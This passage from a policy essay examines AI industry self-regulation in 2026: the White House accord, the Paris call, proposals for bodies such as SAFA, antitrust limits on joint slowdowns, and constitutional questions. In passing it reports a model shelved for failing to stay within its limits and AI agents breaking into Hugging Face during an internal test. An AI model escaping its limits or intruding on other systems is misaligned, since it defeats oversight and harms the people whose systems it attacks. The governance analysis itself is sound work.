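GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a developer showing restraint before any customers were harmed. In late September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said that OpenAI had abandoned plans to release the model in October because it didn't reliably stay within its set limits in tests. No law required OpenAI to do this, and it gave up whatever the model would have earned.

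However, cancelling a release doesn't remove the danger inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad internal use.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay may be less costly than it sounds, since Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

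These decisions are evidence that developers will sometimes accept a real loss for safety. But they came after embarrassing disclosures and while the FTC was investigating the industry, so we can't tell how much the companies would have done without that pressure.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI's September report, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

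Both companies could promise unconditionally to admit an evaluator because doing so is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing. It doesn't let a rival overtake them, although the evaluator may see valuable secrets.

Having evaluators work inside AI companies could still help a lot. METR spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing an attack from weeks earlier. An evaluator already working there might have seen the alert on 27 June and questioned the advice to continue the test.

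But Boeing's delegates also worked inside the company, and that wasn't enough because they depended on its managers. Embedded evaluators will be in a stronger position if someone else employs them and they can take a concern to the government or the public without the company's permission.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, xAI's Elon Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control:

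1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. This covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

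The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties or penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that the accord has no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass audits that checked quite different things.

The companies already did some of these things or had promised to, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The third layer could change the most. In June, the Future of Life Institute's panel found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that some outside testers took money from the developers they tested.

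The signatories and the White House disagree about whether the accord is enough. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accord leaves open turning its four steps into law. But if legislators share Sacks's view, the accord could weaken their interest in a law, as modest voluntary programmes did in the experiments on environmental rules.

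Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, had also helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that began with more than $100 million. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes the group's aim as discouraging AI regulation. OpenAI itself has called for global institutions that could slow development when necessary.

The government has more power over these companies than the accord gives it. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department used export controls to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release in June. States can also act through the courts. By mid-October, eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors, and had modelled their case on New Mexico's against Meta. Neither approach establishes in advance what a good audit looks like or what happens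 to a company that fails one.

### Dates for the accord

The administration's AI task force met for the first time in October. It commissioned a report on cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and asked an official, Emil Michael, to set up a way to report incidents. On 3 December it met the six signatories to discuss carrying out the accord. Reuters gives the dates that the White House announced:

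| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor models and keep them out of other systems |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

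The chemical industry took about 16 years to add compulsory outside audits to Responsible Care. If the AI companies meet these dates, they will have hired auditors within about three months of signing.

But the auditors may start before they have much to audit. The minimum standards are due a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor, and because they are internal, a company can make them easy to meet. The board committees may also meet only weeks after the auditors begin, which is too soon for the auditors to have thoroughly examined a company that trains frontier models. The first reviews could therefore confirm that each company has the right teams and documents without showing whether its controls work. Audits of Responsible Care had the same weakness.

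The companies' promise about the board review was the weakest, because they only aimed to hold a meeting and could miss the date without breaking their word. By early December the main progress was the timetable, and the companies still had to meet its first deadline.

### The Paris call

On 9 November, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting ended with the Paris call for AI safety and security. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) names the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands among the signatories. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face.

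The developers promised to publish their models' abilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts test the models, and have a way to shut them down. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm and set up confidential channels for whistleblowers. Signatories will also put non-sensitive test results into a public database, in a standard format.

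Several of these ideas address the kinds of failure seen in other industries. A confidential channel to the government might have helped Boeing's delegates, and a public database would let outsiders see the kind of information that INPO keeps secret in its grades. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

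Most of the countries and companies with the most influence over AI did not sign. BetaKit reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta hadn't signed, though the call remains open to them. Nvidia and xAI weren't among the ten companies that signed either, so only two of the six companies in the White House accord joined. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that Britain, Japan and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting but are not on the list of signatories. Japan's prime minister stressed afterwards that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

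Signing doesn't guarantee much. Mistral signed in Paris, but when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June, the company still hadn't published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul two years earlier.

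## Plans for a self-regulatory body for frontier AI

Neither the White House accord nor the Paris call created an organisation that can inspect AI developers and punish them. Developers had been asking for one since the summer of 2026, partly for commercial reasons. TechCentral reports that after the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline in June, Anthropic needed two weeks to restore it through a negotiation that the company said had no rules, protocol or playbook. If a permanent body published its tests, companies would at least know in advance what they had to pass.

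Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also wanted a body that could restrict dangerous models, but disagreed about who should control it.

### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body modelled on FINRA, overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as frontier, wherever it came from. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test them for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once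 the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

His text says that the board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. TechCentral reports that the independent experts would have a majority. His wording does not guarantee that, since a board with two independent members out of twelve would also fit it.

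The plan's best feature is that the body would eventually write its own tests and keep them secret, so developers couldn't prepare a model to pass them. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, which gave the makers of PIP implants a chance to prepare.

But the review comes shortly before release, and a body that saw models only then would have had no reason to look at the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could hand over a model three days before release and still comply.

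The threshold would rise as models improve, which creates another gap. Suppose a model that scores 80 needs a review in January, and the threshold rises to 90 by September. A model that scores 85 in September would not need a review, although it is more capable than the one that needed a review in January.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the proposal within a day or so. Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of 2026, but the federal oversight he asked for soon ran into trouble.

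### The watchdog under the SEC

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar. According to the story, which Claims Journal carried as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. AI companies and Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks would jointly set the safety standards. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but Trump hadn't seen it. Nobody had settled what the regulator would test, who would pay for it, or what the SEC would do.

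One reason to have the SEC supervise AI is that it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them (Fortune, 2026). However, that authority comes from securities laws, so the SEC would probably need a new law to supervise the testing of AI models. Its staff would also have trouble telling a good model evaluation from a bad one, whereas the FAA employed engineers who could have understood MCAS if Boeing had described it properly.

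The plan had stalled by September. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) reports that Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed new regulation. It also reports that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

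The administration then took a different course. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a combination of the voluntary accord, the FTC's investigation, and a task force studying how existing liability laws apply to AI companies.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

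According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their earlier promises, and accredit auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing. But ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that people in the industry doubt the center has the expertise and money to examine the most complex models.

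Accrediting auditors may be the most useful of these jobs, since the accord has no common standard for auditors. But the companies that fund SAFA would also be the auditors' main clients. If an auditor's strictness annoyed all three companies, they could threaten its accreditation as well as its contracts. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry-funded evaluators to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which collected fees from the companies whose debt they rated.

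The working group's list of possible leaders shows how hard it is to find people who are both expert and independent. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the Commerce Department's testing centre. The group hadn't yet approached everyone on the list.

Stan reports that the companies haven't set out any enforcement powers for SAFA. INPO can't fine anybody either, but nuclear operators also face an insurer that reads INPO's grades and a regulator that can close their plants, and SAFA has no comparable backing. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission quoted by TechCentral, said voluntary compliance results in "only a suggestion, not a standard". He noted that international standards bodies in finance worked because non-compliance carried real penalties.

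Meta is a problem for any voluntary body. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. The working group didn't expect SAFA's first round of evaluations to include Meta. A company that stayed out could avoid SAFA's costs and still benefit if SAFA made the public trust AI more.

### Amodei's federal agency

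According to TechCentral, Amodei argued in June for a federal agency modelled on the FAA, with legal power to block unsafe models. That same month, he acknowledged in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that Congress can take several years to act while the technology changes completely.

Anthropic has since shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would require regular reviews of the largest developers by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Evaluators would have to tell the department within 72 hours if they found an imminent danger of a kind listed in the bill, a duty Boeing's delegates did not have.

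The draft gives the government a much narrower power to block models than an FAA-style agency would have. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The department would also have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Officials couldn't use the bill to stop a model they expected to enable a cyberattack that cost $900 million and badly injured 40 people. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft without predicting a disaster, because the manufacturer has to show that the aircraft is safe.

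Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further on 30 November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports his warning that the public shouldn't trust big technology companies to regulate themselves. He set out five principles for a law, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in detail:

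1. Developers assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or a third party that the government approves, tests models and audits developers. The authorities can block training and internal use as well as release.
3. Independent evaluators get nearly the same access as employees.
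4. Developers wait about 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the agency can extend the wait.
5. Models that reach a given level of capability have to meet matching safety and security standards.

Unlike Hassabis's review, the first two principles would cover internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day version of the waiting period. It moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, and says it will wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready.

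Some politicians think this is far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

### How the designs compare

| Body | Who must join | Who writes the rules | Who hires the inspectors | Who can stop a release or shut down operations | Who stands above the body |
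|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Nobody by law, but every nuclear operator belongs | INPO, with the utilities | INPO, which also borrows engineers from utilities | The NRC, not INPO | Nobody, though the NRC regulates the same plants |
| FINRA | Every stockbroker | FINRA, with the SEC's approval | FINRA | FINRA can suspend or expel a firm | The SEC and the courts |
| Boeing's ODA | Nobody, since Boeing applies for the authority | The FAA | Boeing, with FAA approval of each new delegate | The FAA | The FAA |
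| Hassabis's standards body | Nobody at first, later every frontier developer that releases models in the US | The body | The body, working with federal agencies and laboratories | Nobody at first, later the body through its tests | The federal government |
| The administration's watchdog | Undecided | The AI and finance industries, with the regulator | Undecided | Undecided | The SEC |
| SAFA | Undecided | SAFA | Undecided | Nobody, on the plans so far | Nobody |
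| Amodei's agency | Developers at or near the frontier | Congress and the agency | The agency, or third parties it approves | The agency (under Anthropic's draft bill, a federal judge) | Congress and the courts |

None of the four AI designs would let a developer's own employees certify its models, so they avoid the worst feature of Boeing's ODA, but they could still repeat other flaws. The FAA was understaffed and relied on Boeing to tell it what was new about the MAX. A standards body would similarly depend on developers to say what had changed in a model, unless its inspectors could read internal records and talk to staff. Amodei's third principle addresses this dependence most directly. The approved third parties in his second principle are riskier. If developers can choose and pay them, these third parties will be much like Europe's notified bodies.

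A changed product also needs a new review. Hassabis wants developers to work with the standards body to fix critical flaws that appear after release, but an ordinary update might make a reviewed model more dangerous without anyone noticing a flaw. Under Amodei's rules, a new frontier model would face several checks, but it isn't clear how large an update must be to trigger them.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

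Suppose five developers could release new models in March but agree to wait until June. Their customers would go without the better models for three months, just as car buyers would have less choice if carmakers agreed to build fewer cars. American courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors that does nothing but restrict output, without weighing its merits. Injured customers can also sue for three times their losses, so the developers would owe $6 billion for a proven loss of $2 billion.

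A good motive may not protect a self-regulatory body from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that forbade engineers to bid against each other on price. The society defended the rule on the grounds that cheap engineering could endanger the public, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says that companies can probably share technical details about threats, flaws and incidents without breaking antitrust law, as officials said in 2014 they could for cybersecurity. Each developer may also slow down on its own. Talks between developers about release dates, training budgets or the pace of progress are much riskier. The joint pause that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed and the slowdown that Hassabis wants his proposed body to coordinate would both require such talks.

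AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern, and the department was considering new guidance. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose structured safety talks instead.

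Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One pointed out that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. But guidance gives companies less protection than an exemption, because customers and state governments can still sue over conduct that the agency issuing it has said it will tolerate.

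The sceptics have the better case on most of SAFA's planned work, because testing standards, incident reports and accredited auditors don't require rivals to agree on when to release anything. The lawyer Evan Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. But Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, goes too far when he says that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. A developer that delays alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival, so it may not delay at all.

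A law could solve this without an antitrust exemption. If Congress required every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, as Amodei suggests, the companies wouldn't need an agreement with each other. Thomas makes a similar point about FINRA, whose members can follow common standards of conduct without antitrust liability because Congress created the system. SAFA would not have that protection.

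### Can Congress give a private body this power?

A body with legal powers faces a constitutional problem that a voluntary one avoids. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't let private parties govern other people without adequate government control. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of the coal industry set working hours and wages for the rest. The Court objected that the law gave some companies power over others whose interests might conflict with theirs. Four years later it upheld a revised law under which industry boards proposed coal prices and a government commission could approve, change or reject them.

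Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) presents an August paper by the law professor Kevin Frazier, *Move Fast and Delegate Things*. Frazier thinks there is a serious argument for giving private experts substantial authority over AI, because the government has limited expertise, slow and sometimes arbitrary procedures, and institutions badly suited to the research needed to improve AI testing. He adds that other countries may accept evaluations from an independent system more readily than from one that the US government runs alone. But he considers this argument incomplete, because audited self-regulation has failed repeatedly and its supporters may underestimate the constitutional barriers.

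Thomas would deal with the doctrine by giving a new federal agency the final say over the body's rules and penalties. That probably works for rules, since the SEC approves FINRA's, but urgent penalties are harder. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because expulsion could destroy the firm before the review took place. A developer whose model a private body had blocked might argue that falling even a month behind its rivals would do it similar harm.

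The supervising agency would therefore have to be able to review such a decision within days, which would require its own AI experts. If it approved whatever the body sent, the arrangement would be harder to defend in court and would protect the public less.

### Who would rule whom

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until 2025, argues that AI companies already have to obey laws on negligence, defective products and deception. She wants officials to enforce these laws, against executives personally where necessary. She compares the plans for AI self-regulation to Meta's, which began around 2018 and, in her view, seemed mainly intended to head off government scrutiny. Juries later found that Meta had concealed evidence of harm to children.

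Khan's comparison with Meta is fair for SAFA, which has no supervisor, but less fair to Amodei, whom she accuses of wanting AI companies to police themselves. He had argued for a federal agency in June. Thomas argues against relying on existing law, saying that courts act after the harm, which may be irreversible, and that a company expecting bankruptcy after a catastrophe will ignore the threat of lawsuits. Khan partly agrees, since she also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing and independent supervision, but she opposes letting the companies run the oversight.

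Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to a few companies writing them for everyone else. Cohere competes with these companies, so he has a commercial interest, but the Supreme Court had much the same objection to the coal law. At SAFA, the three founders would help choose the benchmarks used to decide which of their competitors need a review.

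A review could also cost small developers proportionally more. If it cost $10 million, it would add 0.5 percent to the cost of a $2 billion model but 20 percent to the cost of a $50 million one. Thomas thinks this matters little, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars. He is probably right about companies that train such models from scratch, but wrong about any that reach the frontier cheaply. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would help most startups and universities.

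Developers of open-weight models have a particular reason to worry, because people concerned about misuse will want stricter tests for those models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so a mistake in the review is permanent. A closed developer can withdraw its model or add a safeguard the next day. Stricter tests for open-weight models would therefore make sense for safety, but they would also suit Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Independent directors would be better placed than those companies' employees to decide how strict the tests should be.

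Supporters of an industry body say it could, like FINRA, hire better people and change its rules faster than a government agency. Thomas suggests that developers also lend it safety researchers, much as utilities lend engineers to INPO. Changing rules quickly is an advantage when a test can become useless within months.

The Council on Foreign Relations warns that there is not yet a reliable science of testing frontier models, and that a body with early access to all of them would be a prime target for spies. It recommends that AI companies fund shared testing tools but not the writing of safety standards. This would put the industry's money where it does the least damage, but someone else would have to pay for the standards.

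### The route through the states

States have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 813, as it stood in April 2026, would set up a government commission to license "independent verification organisations". Thomas explains that these organisations could give liability benefits to the AI companies they verify, and that companies could choose whether to take part.

The verifiers wouldn't be employees of the developer, and the state could withdraw their licences, so the bill would avoid two weaknesses of Boeing's ODA. But if the reward for certification saved a developer $100 million in expected lawsuit costs, the developer would be willing to pay a verifier $5 million for a certificate, and it would look for the most lenient verifier available. If the verifier is wrong, the victims may also lose their chance of compensation. The commission would need to recheck the verifiers' work, as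 the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

Another California bill, AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report their misconduct. A register makes it easier to spot an auditor with a bad record, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing and paying a friendly one.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by making audits compulsory. The lawyer Jonathan Tam reports that developers will face annual independent compliance audits from 2028. Annual audits will catch changes that a single review before release would miss, though an AI model can change many times in a year. But if auditors only confirm that a developer followed its own safety framework, a developer with a vague framework will pass easily, as chemical companies could pass audits of their management systems without cutting pollution.

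Congress could override these laws. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state rules on outside evaluation, risk disclosure and incident reporting, although Amodei wrote in November that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed in many areas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. The bill would also require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

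Democrats will control Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to pass an AI law. If Trump vetoed it, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him.
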